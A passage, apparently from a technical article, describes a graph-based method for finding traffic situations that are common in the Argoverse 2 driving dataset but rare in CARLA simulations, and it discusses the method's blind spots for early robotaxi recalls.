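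They then defined 18 common patterns of two to five road users, such as a vehicle that cuts in front of another at an intersection. An algorithm checks whether any part of each scene's graph matches one of them. They applied the method to 17,000 scenes from the Argoverse 2 training set and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The table gives the share of scenes that contain each pattern. In a "cut-out", the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another vehicle in front of it.

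| Pattern | Argoverse 2 | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another, no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

A team that tested its software only in these simulated scenes would hardly test it on cut-outs at intersections. The reason for the higher figure for simple following is less clear. Mühlenstädt and Bause attribute it to an emphasis on highway driving, but the simulation may just have had less traffic. Each run contained 20 to 60 vehicles, whereas an Argoverse 2 scenario averages 73 tracks.

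The method also flags gaps within a pattern, which are speed ranges where Argoverse 2 has a meaningful number of vehicles and CARLA has less than 15 per cent of that density. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and another alongside, for instance, CARLA had too few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 m/s.

It also counts which patterns occur together, but these results are harder to interpret. The largest reported gap is for following combined with overtaking, which occurs in 15.2 per cent of Argoverse 2 scenes and 1.8 per cent of those in CARLA, but overtaking isn't one of the 18 patterns the paper defines.

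The patterns covered only 62 per cent of the road users, so Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to summarise each graph as 192 numbers. During training, the network received two slightly altered copies of each graph and learned to give them similar summaries. Scenes with similar traffic should then end up close together, and a scene far from all the others may be a situation that the dataset barely covers. This method doesn't require anyone to define the situation in advance.

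A company could use either version before it enters a new city. It would take its first local recordings as the reference and look for patterns, speeds and combinations that are common there but rare in its training data. This comparison needs no forecasts, so it could begin right after the first mapping drives. It would measure differences in the traffic rather than the errors they cause, and it would miss anything the graphs leave out.

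The current graphs would leave out the most important features of both early recalls. They use only four types of road user, so an articulated bus is recorded as a vehicle like any other. Most of the analysis also treats each moment separately, but the Cruise collision depended on the front of the bus being visible and then hidden. In Phoenix, the tow truck and the pickup would have counted as two ordinary vehicles close together, because the graphs don't record which way a vehicle is facing. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that users can add heading and other details, but a developer would first have to realise that heading matters.
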